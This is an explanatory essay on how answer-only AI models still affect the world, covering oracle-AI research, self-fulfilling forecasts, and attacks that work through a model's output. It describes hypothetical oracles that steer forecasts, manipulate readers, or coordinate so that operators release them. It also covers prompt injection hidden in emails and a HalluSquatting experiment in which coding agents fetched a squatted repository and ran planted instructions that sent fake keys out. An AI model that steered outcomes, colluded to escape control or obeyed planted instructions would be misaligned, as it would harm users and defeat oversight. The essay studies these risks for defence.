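# How AI models that only give advice still act on the world

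## What an advisory model is and how its output reaches the world

An advisory model is an AI model that is only permitted to output text, numbers or code. A person or another program then decides what to do with the output. Examples include a chatbot with no access to other software and a program that estimates the chance that a borrower will default. Older writing on AI safety uses the word "oracle" for a system that can only answer questions.

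People usually contrast an advisory model with an agent, a model that can act through tools, for example by sending an email, running a command on a computer or placing an order. In current systems, the difference lies in the setup around the model. Most chatbots and most agents are built on language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and a language model outputs text in both roles. In an agent, surrounding software finds the text that amounts to "send this email" and sends the email. In an advisory system, no software is supposed to do that. A programmer can therefore turn an adviser into an agent by connecting its output to a mail server.

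In many cases, some from experiments and some from ordinary use, a model's answer alone has been enough to produce an effect that nobody had planned, even though many people have expected limiting a model to advice to make it much safer.

### Why a system that only answers looks safe

*Tools versus agents*, a post on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI risk, divides the work of such systems into two steps. The system first calculates which action would most increase some chosen quantity. An agent then carries out that action, whereas a "tool" summarises the calculation for its user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that would score well. For example, if someone asks for a way to prevent human suffering, the system might find two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases. An agent might kill everyone, while a tool would list both plans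 and the user would choose to cure all diseases.

The first step is the same in both systems. All the protection comes from the person reading the list, and it works only as well as that person understands what each plan would do. It is easy to reject a plan that kills everyone, but harder to notice one bad consequence in the ninth step of a plan.

The proposal is older than language models. Eric Drexler suggested in 1986 that people could confine very advanced machines and study their outputs before using them, and LessWrong's *Oracle AI* entry credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) complained that people kept reinventing the idea, usually starting from the claim that a system that only answers questions would need no goals. He replied that finding a good answer among all possible replies is a demanding search, and that a system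 that does it well must contain something that works like a goal of answering. He also doubted that sealing the system in a box would help, since "human beings are not secure systems" and the system would still have to communicate with them.

The standard academic treatment came four years later, when Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, defined an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They worried that a system far more intelligent than people would have great power to direct the future according to goals that might be flawed. Solving that problem in general had proved harder than expected, so they examined this narrower design and ways of controlling it, including physical isolation. They also considered which questions might be safe to ask and whether the oracle could win over its keepers. They concluded that an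 oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but "still remains potentially dangerous".

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that perfectly isolating an AI system would still leave one problem, which is that "the AI can affect the world through its answers".

Most of this literature concerns hypothetical systems much cleverer than their users, so a reader may reasonably discount it. But a commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* made a point that applies to any advisory model: "An Oracle has rather obvious actuators: it produces advice." An actuator is the part of a machine that moves something. The same discussion includes the observation that a system with weaker actuators can do less for its owner. That seems right, since advice that changes nothing is worthless. The simplest remedy, removing the model's effects, would therefore remove its benefit too. The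 operator can only influence which effects the model has, and through whom.

### Output, recipient, effect

A recipient is the program, data store, person or training run that takes a model's output and acts on it. A route is the path from the output, through a recipient, to an effect in the world.

For example, a company might give its office staff an assistant that replies only in a chat window and cannot send mail or open files. An employee in the accounts department pastes in a supplier's emails and asks which invoices are due. The assistant's reply leads to a payment when she reads it and pays an invoice.

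The reply also contains a spreadsheet formula for late fees, which she copies into a workbook that the payment system reads every night. The recipient of the formula is a program, which applies it to several hundred accounts without anyone looking at it again. Meanwhile, the chat software saves a short note from the conversation that this supplier's invoices are routine, and adds it to her later conversations. The recipient of the note is a data store. The note has no effect until some weeks later, when she asks about a different invoice and it influences the reply.

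The last and slowest route is through training. The assistant's vendor collects conversations and uses them to improve the next version. Training gives a model its abilities. A computer runs through a large body of examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers, a little at a time, so that its outputs come closer to the wanted ones. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, which can consist of a few thousand saved replies. On this route, the recipient of the output is a training run, and the effect is a change in how a later model answers people who never saw the original conversation.

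The assistant never gained a tool, and the company could truthfully go on describing it as answer-only. The routes differed in how much human judgement came between the assistant's output and its effect. The employee read the advice about the invoice and may have glanced at the formula. Probably nobody looked at the note, and a vendor that collects millions of conversations cannot have people review each one. A single sentence can also take several routes at once, so someone who checks one route learns little about the others.

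### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer security researchers have studied a related problem for half a century. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, which he called a service, on confidential data. The customer wants the result, but also wants to be certain that the service passes none of the data to its owner. Preventing unauthorised access to files is not enough, because the service could remember the data until its owner next called it, or write them to a temporary file that the owner could read. It could encode them in the bill, which the owner must receive. It could also vary its balance between computing and disk use, so that another program on the same machine could decode a message from the changes in speed.

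Lampson sorted these leaks into three groups. Some use storage that the operating system maintains. Others use what he called legitimate channels, such as the bill. The rest use covert channels, which he described as "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load on the machine. Later usage broadened the term "covert channel". The *covert channel* entry in the glossary of NIST, the United States standards agency, defines it as an unintended or unauthorised channel that lets two cooperating parties pass information against the security policy without exceeding their access rights. A side channel involves an observer instead of a partner. According to NIST's *side channel* entry, the attacker infers a secret from such things as a program's running time, memory use, power consumption or electromagnetic emissions.

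An advisory model's routes to the world are side channels only in the looser sense that they have effects outside the system's intended use. Most of them run through the model's permitted output, in full view. Lampson's confinement problem excludes that output by definition, because a confined program may send information to its caller. Lampson did mention that a service can also harm its customer by failing to perform as advertised. He saw no general technical solution to this short of certifying the program, and he set it aside, noting that incorrect outputs at least leave the customer with evidence. That is less reassuring for advice, because someone who follows a slightly slanted recommendation may never find out that it was slanted.

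Even so, much of the note still applies, and Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, borrowed its vocabulary for AI. Lampson insisted that confinement is a constraint someone imposes on a program when it runs, not a property of the program. Being advisory is likewise a constraint on how a model is run. He required a confined program to be memoryless, meaning that it keeps no information from one call to the next. An assistant with saved notes breaks that rule. He also held that if a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, the second program must be confined too. By analogy, the workbook that applies the assistant's formula is part of the system whose safety is in question, even if the system diagram omits it.

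To stop leaks through the bill, Lampson proposed that the customer determine it in advance, as a company does with a purchase order. This does not work for an advisory model's answer, because a customer who could determine the answer in advance would have no reason to ask. The remaining option is to narrow the range of answers. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted bill could carry only a few bits or tens of bits of hidden information (a bit is one yes-or-no choice). Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly proposed a "low-bandwidth" oracle that can choose only from a list of answers its operators consider safe.

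They also pointed out a weakness in limiting the length of answers. Suppose that any five-bit message is safe, and an operator asks two oracles a question with a ten-bit answer, getting half from each. The combined answer can be dangerous even though each half is safe. A more ordinary problem is that even a single "yes" can approve a loan if the recipient is a program that pays out on "yes".

Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel through which even a moderately complex system could leak information. His own list included only the leaks he could think of. A list of the routes by which an advisory model's output reaches the world is limited in the same way and may be incomplete.

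### Three questions to keep apart

When harm follows from an advisory model's answer, what the model was "trying" to do is only one of three separate questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

Whether an output can cause an effect depends at least as much on the recipient as on the model. A wrong late-fee formula wastes ten minutes of the accounts employee's time if she recalculates every fee by hand, but it leads to wrong payments if the payment system picks it up overnight. In principle, one can test whether the output causes an effect by changing the output, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the result changes. This test applies whether or not the model has goals. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book on superintelligence, counts calculators as narrow oracles, and a faulty calculator can cause a bridge to collapse.

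Training may or may not have rewarded the model for causing the effect. Much modern training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may depend on the output alone, such as whether it matches a known correct answer, or on what the output brought about, such as a sale. An assistant trained on its users' ratings falls between these cases, because training rewards it for pleasing the reader, which is an effect on a person, but not for any particular payment.

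*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI, a question-answering system meant to have no goals. The online discussion of the proposal was largely about this second question. One participant described a spectrum. At one end, a system is trained on a company's share price and acts many times a second over runs that last years. This training selects for whatever moves the price, so a competent system trained this way would almost certainly be a powerful agent. The reinforcement training of current language models is far from that end, with shorter runs and looser ties to the outside world. At the other end, a system's training score depends only on its outputs. The training doesn't select those outputs for their consequences, so in this participant's view it is much less likely to produce a dangerous agent.

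Another participant thought the line between agents and non-agents was less sharp, because people can accidentally build an agent out of an oracle wherever its outputs lead to events in a consistent way, even with no feedback. The reply was that an oracle chooses its answers by a standard such as truth, which does not depend on what the reader will do next, so acting on its answers does not make it an agent in the worrying sense. That reply is persuasive for most questions, but its author acknowledged an exception for forecasts that help to bring about what they predict, since their truth does depend on what readers do. The exchange also left unanswered the practical worry that people will ask an oracle what code to put into a robot, and then put it in.

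Wrong advice can come from an accident, an outside attacker or the model's own aim. Suppose the assistant gives the wrong bank account for the supplier, and the employee pays it. The model may have got a digit wrong. Or the supplier's email may have contained an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI system reading it to give a different account number. In this attack, called prompt injection, the model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, as if its user had given them. The user's request and the pasted email reach a language model as one run of text, and the model has no reliable way to tell commands from quoted text. NIST (2025) maintains a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. The OECD summary of it lists both direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types the instructions, and indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants them in material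 the model will later read.

The remaining possibility is that the model had an aim of its own. The Scientist AI discussion describes a powerful agent as one whose outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent them. If the assistant had an aim in this sense, its replies would change with the circumstances so that the money still reached the same account. For example, it might offer a new pretext once the employee began to check account numbers. One wrong payment cannot show this, because it fits all three explanations. The explanations also call for different repairs. Checking account numbers against a trusted list would catch the garbled digit and this particular injection, but it would do little about a model whose replies adapt to the check.

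## Forecasts that change what they forecast

An honest answer from a system nobody has tampered with can still change the world. Suppose a widely trusted model forecasts that share prices will rise. People buy shares because of the forecast, and prices rise. If the model had forecast a fall, people would have sold and prices would have fallen. Either forecast would have come true, so accuracy alone cannot determine which one the model should give.

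*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces this problem to a debate that began in the 1920s about whether anyone could predict social events if the public heard the prediction. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Simon, answered the sceptics by proving that if small changes in a forecast cause only small changes in the outcome, at least one forecast, called a fixed point, will still be correct after people have reacted to it. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for a prediction whose publication changes the probability of what it predicts.

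### A forecast that raises a company's profit

Armstrong and O'Rourke built an example with 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the oracle's forecast, company number *i* makes a profit of 26 − *i*, so the first makes 25 and the last makes nothing. If investors and customers do see the forecast, the profit is 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast.

If an oracle publishes a forecast of 6 for the company that would make 6 without a forecast, the actual profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. If it publishes 7.8 instead, the profit rises to 4.2 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88. A forecast *p* that comes true must satisfy *p* = 4.2 + 0.6*p*, which gives 0.4*p* = 4.2 and *p* = 10.5. Any lower forecast turns out too low, and any higher one too high.

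Therefore, if the oracle's reward depends on the accuracy of its published forecasts, its best answer is 10.5, and the company makes 4.5 more than it would have without the oracle. This can happen even though nobody asked for higher profits and raising them is not the oracle's goal. The oracle also doesn't have to be good at arguing, as long as readers act on its forecast.

In this example, the oracle has little room to steer the outcome, because only one forecast would come true if published. The concern is greater when several forecasts would, because something must then determine which one the oracle publishes.

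### Why a reward for accuracy can favour steering

A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring forecasts under which reporting one's true belief earns the highest expected score. Under the quadratic rule, for example, the score is twice the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. Someone who believes that the chance of rain is 70% expects a score of 0.58 from saying 70%, and only 0.40 from saying 100%.

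That guarantee assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examined what happens without the assumption. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. They chose a formula for the readers' reaction under which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true. Applying the quadratic rule to that formula gives these scores:

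| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

The two honest forecasts of 10% and 90% score the same, although the first leaves the bank fairly safe and the second probably destroys it. The highest-scoring forecast, that a run is certain, is slightly wrong and is the worst of the five for the bank. It scores higher because a nearly settled outcome is easier to forecast well than one that could go either way. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) repeats the most extreme version of this worry, that a dead human is much more predictable than a live one.

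The bank is not an isolated case. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which only one forecast would come true, yet another forecast scores higher. This can happen even when the forecast's influence is weak, meaning that a change in the forecast changes the outcome by a smaller amount. They also proved that if one draws the public's reaction at random from a broad class of smooth reactions, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never exactly correct, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome zero probability.

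The size of the error depends on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. For the quadratic scoring rule, the error has a proven ceiling that shrinks in proportion to that influence, so an oracle that hardly anyone heeds has little to gain from misreporting. In toy simulations with five possible outcomes and 1,000 randomly generated reactions to the forecast, 948 runs finished. In those runs, the highest-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers.

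A better scoring rule can solve part of the problem when there are only two outcomes. If the designer knows a limit on the forecast's influence, some rule will keep the error as small as the designer likes. But the rule is very lopsided. It might have to pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two-thirds, and a few cents when it is near one-half. If several forecasts would come true, the rule still favours either the highest or the lowest of them. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that with three or more outcomes, some error remains possible under any proper scoring rule, and that it grows with the forecast's influence.

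These theorems assume a forecaster that knows how the public would react to every possible forecast and picks the one with the highest expected score. Training doesn't necessarily produce such a forecaster. Suppose a developer publishes a forecast, records what happens, adjusts the model to match and publishes again, each time treating the outcome as if the forecast had not affected it. Under suitable conditions, this procedure settles on a fixed point without selecting it for its score. For the company, the forecasts would run 6, 7.8, 8.88 and so on towards 10.5. For the bank, the forecasts would gradually fall to 10% if the first was 50%, and rise to 90% if the first was 70%. The bank's survival would then depend on an arbitrary starting value, even though the procedure doesn't aim at either outcome.

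### Scoring an answer that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's main remedy is to score the oracle only on answers that cannot influence anything. They assume the worst about the system, namely that it is arbitrarily intelligent and would earn its greatest reward by escaping from human control. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. The operators ask for the value of some measurable quantity *F*, such as a company's profit, and the oracle produces an answer *o*.
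2. A random draw decides whether people will see the answer. With some small probability they will not, an event called an erasure, *E*.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down at once with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value of *F* and pays the oracle according to a proper scoring rule *S*.

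The reward is therefore R = I_E × S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The reward is zero whenever someone could read the answer, so manipulating readers cannot increase it. (A causal influence diagram, a graph of what affects what, would show no path from the answer through its readers to the reward.) When an erasure happens, the answer cannot affect *F*, so the scoring rule's usual guarantee holds and the best answer is the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the forecast. The small chance of an erasure lowers the expected reward but does not change which answer maximizes it.

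For the company in the example, this oracle reports 6. People read the forecast and react, and the company makes 7.8. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way. Its error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones, because their formula always puts the profit 30% above a published forecast. The experiment shows how much the safeguard reduces accuracy. It isn't evidence that oracles steer, because the only oracle they trained was designed to avoid steering.

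The design also restricts what people can ask. An oracle can predict whether a medical treatment works only if, during an erasure, someone still tests the treatment and the automatic system receives the result. The operators must also avoid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. Otherwise the first oracle's hidden answer is scored after people have read the second oracle's answer.

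In practice people would probably break that last rule. In a post on the Alignment Forum, the researchers Rubi and Johannes point out that operators want answers and will rephrase a question until they get one. They also describe two companies that each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts as if nobody will read its own answer, but allows for the public's reaction to the other's. In the profit example, each would have to report 4.2 plus 0.6 times the other's forecast, and the only consistent pair is 10.5 and 10.5. Together the oracles would produce a self-fulfilling forecast, even though each was designed to avoid one. Asking about a world with no oracles would avoid this, but nobody knows how to train a system for that question, and the answer would describe a world rather unlike ours.

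Heitzig objects to asking an AI what would happen if nobody read its answer. Anyone who reads the answer knows that this condition is false, so the forecast describes a world the reader is not in. This hardly matters for a forecast of tomorrow's weather, but it matters a lot when people react strongly to the forecast, which is also when the danger of steering is greatest.

### Limiting the list of answers

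Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design is the low-bandwidth oracle, which picks from its operators' list of safe answers. People read every answer and act on it, and the reward depends on both the answer and what happens next. For example, an oracle might have to name which share on a list will do best over the next week. Its reward would be 1 if that share comes first and 0 if it comes last, with evenly spaced rewards for the ranks in between.

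The list keeps out long manipulative messages, but an answer can still affect whether it comes true, since investors may buy the share that the oracle names. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely. Other questions need a way to judge the answer. For instance, if the oracle recommends a research project, the operators can fund both that project and a randomly chosen one, then base the oracle's reward on the difference between their results.

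In the earlier example, a ten-bit answer is split between two oracles. Each half is one of 32 possible messages, few enough to check one by one, but together they make 1,024 combinations that nobody has checked. This is a risk when the operators can judge only the complete answer. If some combination would get both oracles released, and so earn them more than a correct answer would, each oracle does best by supplying its half of that combination.

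The remedy is to verify the first half, give the first oracle its reward and shut it down before starting the second oracle, so that the first gains nothing from what the second does. Similarly, if a single oracle answers a series of questions, its reward must depend only on the next answer, because a reward that accumulates over many answers could favour a sequence whose steps are each harmless but harmful together.

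### Making forecasters compete

A forecast influences events through what people do in response, so one could ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. Hudson starts from a 2010 result by Othman and Sandholm that explains why this can fail. Suppose a manager chooses whichever of two plans has the better forecast, and the plans' true chances of success are 50% and 25%. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Honest forecasts lead the manager to choose the first plan, for an expected score of −0.69. If the forecaster falsely gives the first plan a 20% chance, the manager chooses the second, and the expected score rises to −0.56 because a plan that will probably fail is easier to forecast than one with even odds. The manager never tries the first plan, and so never discovers that its forecast was false.

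Hudson's solution is to consult at least two forecasters and give each its own score minus the average score of the others. Steering the manager towards a more predictable plan then raises every forecaster's own score equally, so none of them gains from it. Suppose one forecaster tells the same lie and its rival reports 50%. A manager who goes by the more favourable forecast for each plan chooses the first plan. The liar scores −0.92 and the rival −0.69, so the liar ends up 0.22 behind.

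Hudson proved that with this scoring the manager takes the best plan in every equilibrium, meaning every set of forecasts in which no forecaster could gain by changing only its own. The forecasts for that plan are also correct. Another theorem shows that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind have this property. Hudson concludes that honest forecasts about decisions are very unlikely to arise by accident.

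The theorems assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which real forecasters do not. The manager must also stick to a decision rule announced in advance. Even then, forecasts for plans the manager does not choose may be somewhat wrong.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in a toy world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately adjusted the networks according to how their forecasts changed a simulated manager's decision, which gave them an incentive to steer it. Networks trained without competition learned to forecast well for the action the manager took, but their forecasts for all the actions together got worse and the manager's results stopped improving. Networks trained in competition avoided these problems, and competition also reduced steering in networks that had already learned it.

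### Answering with a range

Heitzig accepts that a forecast influences events, because people consult an oracle to act on its answers. He is concerned with how the oracle chooses between several answers that would all come true. He imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true, though 80% only precariously. Nothing in her question determines which forecast to give, so an oracle that picks one is making a decision about the company on other grounds.

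His oracle reports a set of probabilities instead. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if people acted on the set, or any part of it, as the answer. In symbols, C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}, where f(C′) is the chance of success after people hear the answer C′. Several sets may meet this condition, so the oracle has to report the smallest. The Knaster–Tarski theorem, a standard result about ordered collections, guarantees that a smallest set exists, so there is only one answer the oracle can give.

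Heitzig treats the empty set as a refusal to answer. Because the empty set is part of every set, the reported set always includes the probability that would hold if the oracle gave no information. Heitzig also proved a simpler result for oracles that must answer with an unbroken range, assuming that a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, that the reaction has no sudden jumps, and that a range never provokes a stronger reaction than the individual values in it would. The answer then runs from the no-information value to the fixed point that someone would reach by starting there and asking repeatedly. For the company that would make a profit of 6 if its forecast went unread, the answer would be "between 6 and 10.5".

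For the startup, Heitzig sets the no-information probability at 40% and assumes that vague answers pull the outcome back towards that figure, which breaks the last of those conditions. The smallest set is then a continuous range from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%, so it omits 80% and 90%. A variant that must include every self-fulfilling forecast gives 10% to 90%.

Heitzig leaves open which version is better. The choice would matter to the founder, because the first answer might scare off her investors and they would learn very little from the second. A person would at least choose between the versions in advance, for all questions at once.

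The existence results are theorems, but the startup example is numerical and assumes an invented reaction. To use the method, the oracle would need an estimate of how people would react to every answer it might give, even though only the answer it gives produces data.

### Scientist AI

The Scientist AI project tries to train a predictor that has no preference about what its predictions bring about. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes agency as resting on the means to affect the world, goal-directedness and intelligence. The project pursues intelligence while limiting the other two.

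*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 proposal, acknowledged that even a pure predictor might come to steer events. If training rewarded long-term accuracy, a good strategy might be to make the world more predictable. A system that aimed only to be correct might still find that any of several forecasts would come true if it made them, and so in effect be free to choose among them. It would have the same freedom when given a question with an impossible premise, because the answer has no defined probability and any number would satisfy the training objective.

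The first responses to this problem were to train the model on a fixed body of data, ask it only questions with a single correct probability, and keep no memory between questions. Users could also ask what would happen if the answer had no effect on the world. The proposal also argued that training would favour short explanations of the data, and that a hidden agenda makes an explanation longer. If the agenda added ten bits, the explanation would be 1,024 times less probable at the outset. The proposal called for more research on that point.

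*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) deals with self-fulfilling forecasts more directly. Its predictor estimates how likely an event is if the system releases a particular answer. For the company, it would estimate a profit of 7.8 if the system releases a forecast of 6, and 10.5 if it releases a forecast of 10.5. A separate program, which people can inspect, then looks for an answer that matches the predictor's own estimate of what will follow. If several match, the program still has to choose between self-fulfilling forecasts, but it does so by a written rule that an auditor can see, such as picking the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If none matches, it can take the closest. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of a specified harm too far.

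No part of training may reward or select a predictor because of what happened after people received its answers. This rules out choosing between saved versions of a model by their accuracy after release. In the bank run example, a version that said a run was certain would cause one, and so would look more accurate than a version that honestly forecast 10%. Records of what followed a forecast may be included in the data for later training, but only as ordinary observations.

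The main theorem sets an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. If the share were one in a million and the factor 100, the limit would be one in 10,000.

The proof takes only a few lines, so the safety case depends on whether both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues did not measure either number, but they argue that both are small because a dangerous predictor would have to make many coordinated errors and nothing in its training would lead it to make them.

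The argument covers only harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones, so a single moderately wrong forecast that starts a bank run could fall outside it. It also leaves out honest mistakes, misuse, prompt injection and Rubi and Johannes's concern, which was interaction between several predictors. There is another gap in the paper's example of a randomly drifting number that forecasts can push. The paper's formal condition for a disinterested predictor rules out one that drives the number towards a target on one side of zero, but allows one that holds it at zero. The paper sets out requirements for a system that nobody has yet built in full. The training needs records of who claimed what, and the paper gives no finished method for producing them from ordinary text.

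### Evidence from language models

None of these papers reports a deployed language model that steered events through its forecasts. The only trained system that learned to steer was in Hudson's toy world, where the training deliberately rewarded steering.

Basic language-model training does not reward steering. It scores predictions of the next word with the logarithmic scoring rule, which is proper, and the text already exists, so no prediction can change it. Rubi and Johannes point out that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because past data contain no cases in which the model's own forecast affected the outcome. The data therefore cannot determine whether a model that people later consult will take the effects of its forecasts into account.

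Hudson lists four ways steering could still arise. A model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Habits it learned from past data might carry over in an unexpected way once people read its forecasts. Developers might build powerful models by some method other than the usual gradual adjustment. Finally, selection between models, for instance through market competition, could produce steering without any model planning it. A newspaper could publish forecasts from several models for a few years and keep the one with the best record, which in the bank example would be the model that always announces a run.

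## Code and markup that run without being read

A forecast changes events only if people read it and act on it. But when a model's output goes to a program that treats text as instructions, the output may take effect before anyone has read it.

### How text becomes an instruction

A computer stores both poems and programs as strings of characters. The software that opens the characters determines what happens to them. A late-fee formula does nothing in a chat window, but a spreadsheet calculates it. A browser displays HTML, the markup language of web pages, and runs JavaScript, the programming language that makes pages respond to clicks. A terminal, the window where programmers type commands, runs commands that someone pastes into it.

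The Python library Vanna.AI let people ask questions of a database in plain English. A language model translated each question into a database query, and the library ran it. The model could also write code to plot the result as a chart, and the library ran that code without checking what it did. Someone could therefore word a question so that the model wrote code for another purpose, and the computer hosting the library would run it. The security company JFrog disclosed the flaw, listed as CVE-2024-5565, in June 2024. Vanna's developers responded with a guide that advised anyone offering the charting feature to isolate it from their other systems.

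The model in Vanna.AI had an advisory role: it wrote queries and charts and had no tool for running commands. But the library ran the model's plotting code automatically, so the lack of a tool made little difference.

### Package names that models invent

Programmers build most software partly from packages, which are bundles of code that other people share through public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone can publish a package under a name that isn't taken, and a one-line command downloads and installs it. Installing a package can run some of its code immediately, so the name in the command determines whose code the computer runs.

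Language models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, which researchers call package hallucination. This happens because a model predicts likely text, and it can produce a plausible name that no real package has. Usually the installation fails with an error message. But if someone notices the invented name and publishes a harmful package under it, the same command installs that package. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word "slopsquatting" for this, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

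Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of invented package names in *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), which tested 16 models on Python and JavaScript. *PackMonitor* (2026), a later paper on preventing invented names, gives the scale as about 40,000 programming questions and more than a million recommended packages. At least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download. Altogether the models invented 205,474 different names. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated a sample of the questions ten times, 43% of the invented names came back every time. An attacker can register a name that keeps returning and wait for a model to recommend it again, but can do little with a name that appears only once.

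Rates vary a great deal. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of the programming language Rust, notes that earlier work found differences by model, model size and programming language. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (August 2026) reported that eight models invented 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended under default settings. That is higher than either of the 2025 averages, but at least two of the eight models were tiny by current standards. One of them, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, invented 48,330 of the 100,896 packages it recommended. The average is therefore a poor guide to the much larger models that most programmers now use.

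The result also depends on how invented packages are counted, because Python's built-in modules do not appear in its package registry. Mistaking them for invented packages would have raised the researchers' figure from 24.7% to 32.3%.

The models in these measurements were advisers. They wrote code, and the researchers checked the package names in it against a registry's list. The results show how often a model creates an opening for an attacker, but not how often a programmer then installs the package.

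### HalluSquatting

In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (July 2026) traced the error further, from a model's answer to a command running on a computer. They studied software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and called the attack HalluSquatting. A project's GitHub address contains the owner's name and the project's name. People tend to remember only the project's name, so they give the model that name and leave it to supply the owner's.

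The researchers first tested six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic purely as advisers. The models had no search tool and only had to print the command that would download a given project. They gave the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers for ten projects from 2025, compared with 0.9% for five famous projects from 2013 to 2018. In 53 of the 60 combinations of model and recent project, the model failed in all 100 attempts.

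Spira and colleagues attribute the gap to training data, because the models got a recent project right only if it predated their official training cutoff. Those models are now several releases old, but newer models have the same difficulty with any project that appears after their own training data ends.

Many of the wrong answers would have been useless to an attacker. Some contained an obvious placeholder such as "username", and many others named a real but unrelated person or company. But 27% of the answers for recent projects named an owner who did not exist, and anyone could have registered that name. The errors were also fairly predictable. In 26 of the 60 pairings, a single address made up more than half of the model's answers.

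The next tests used coding assistants, which are agents that can search the web and run commands. Search made a very large difference. Across 1,381 attempts with Cursor CLI, the address was right 93.4% of the time when the assistant had searched for it. When it had not, only 4 of 442 addresses were right. The researchers did not randomly assign which attempts included a search, so other factors may explain some of the difference. Still, the plain models, which could not search, did nearly as badly as the assistant did without searching.

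How often an assistant searched depended on the product and the model inside it. Gemini CLI, Google's assistant, searched in about 15% of attempts, and 82% of the usable addresses it produced for recent projects were wrong. In Cursor CLI, four models searched most of the time and were wrong in 1.5% to 8% of cases, while Claude Opus 4.5 made no errors in 155 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in 31% of attempts and was wrong in 71.5%.

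The wording of the request mattered too. Spira and colleagues sometimes asked Cursor CLI to download a project and sometimes asked it only to print the command for doing so. The table shows the results for two models, averaged over five projects:

| Model | Request | Attempts with a search | Wrong addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Download the project | 99% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Print the command | 2% | 98% |
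| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Download the project | 21% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Print the command | 49% | 50% |

Gemini 3 Flash gave far worse answers when asked for advice than when asked to act, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better when asked for advice. Restricting a model to advice can therefore make its advice less reliable if the model no longer looks anything up. But a wrong command from an advice-only model does nothing until a person runs it.

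The researchers registered the owner name that models most often invented for one popular project. They put test instructions in the copy that the assistants downloaded, and asked six coding assistants for the project 20 times in each setup. In 20% to 65% of the attempts, depending on the setup, the assistant fetched the wrong copy and carried out the instructions in it. Some of the instructions made the assistant run a script that sent fake access keys to the researchers. Some assistants read the downloaded files unprompted, while others did so only after the user asked an ordinary follow-up question, such as how to run the project.

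Personal assistants did worse. OpenClaw and two related products, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, can install add-ons called skills from an online marketplace, and the full attack succeeded against them in 40% to 100% of attempts. The user gave the skill's name, but the assistant often changed it before searching for it. Of 140 requests for 14 skills, 127 led to a name that no skill on the marketplace had been using.

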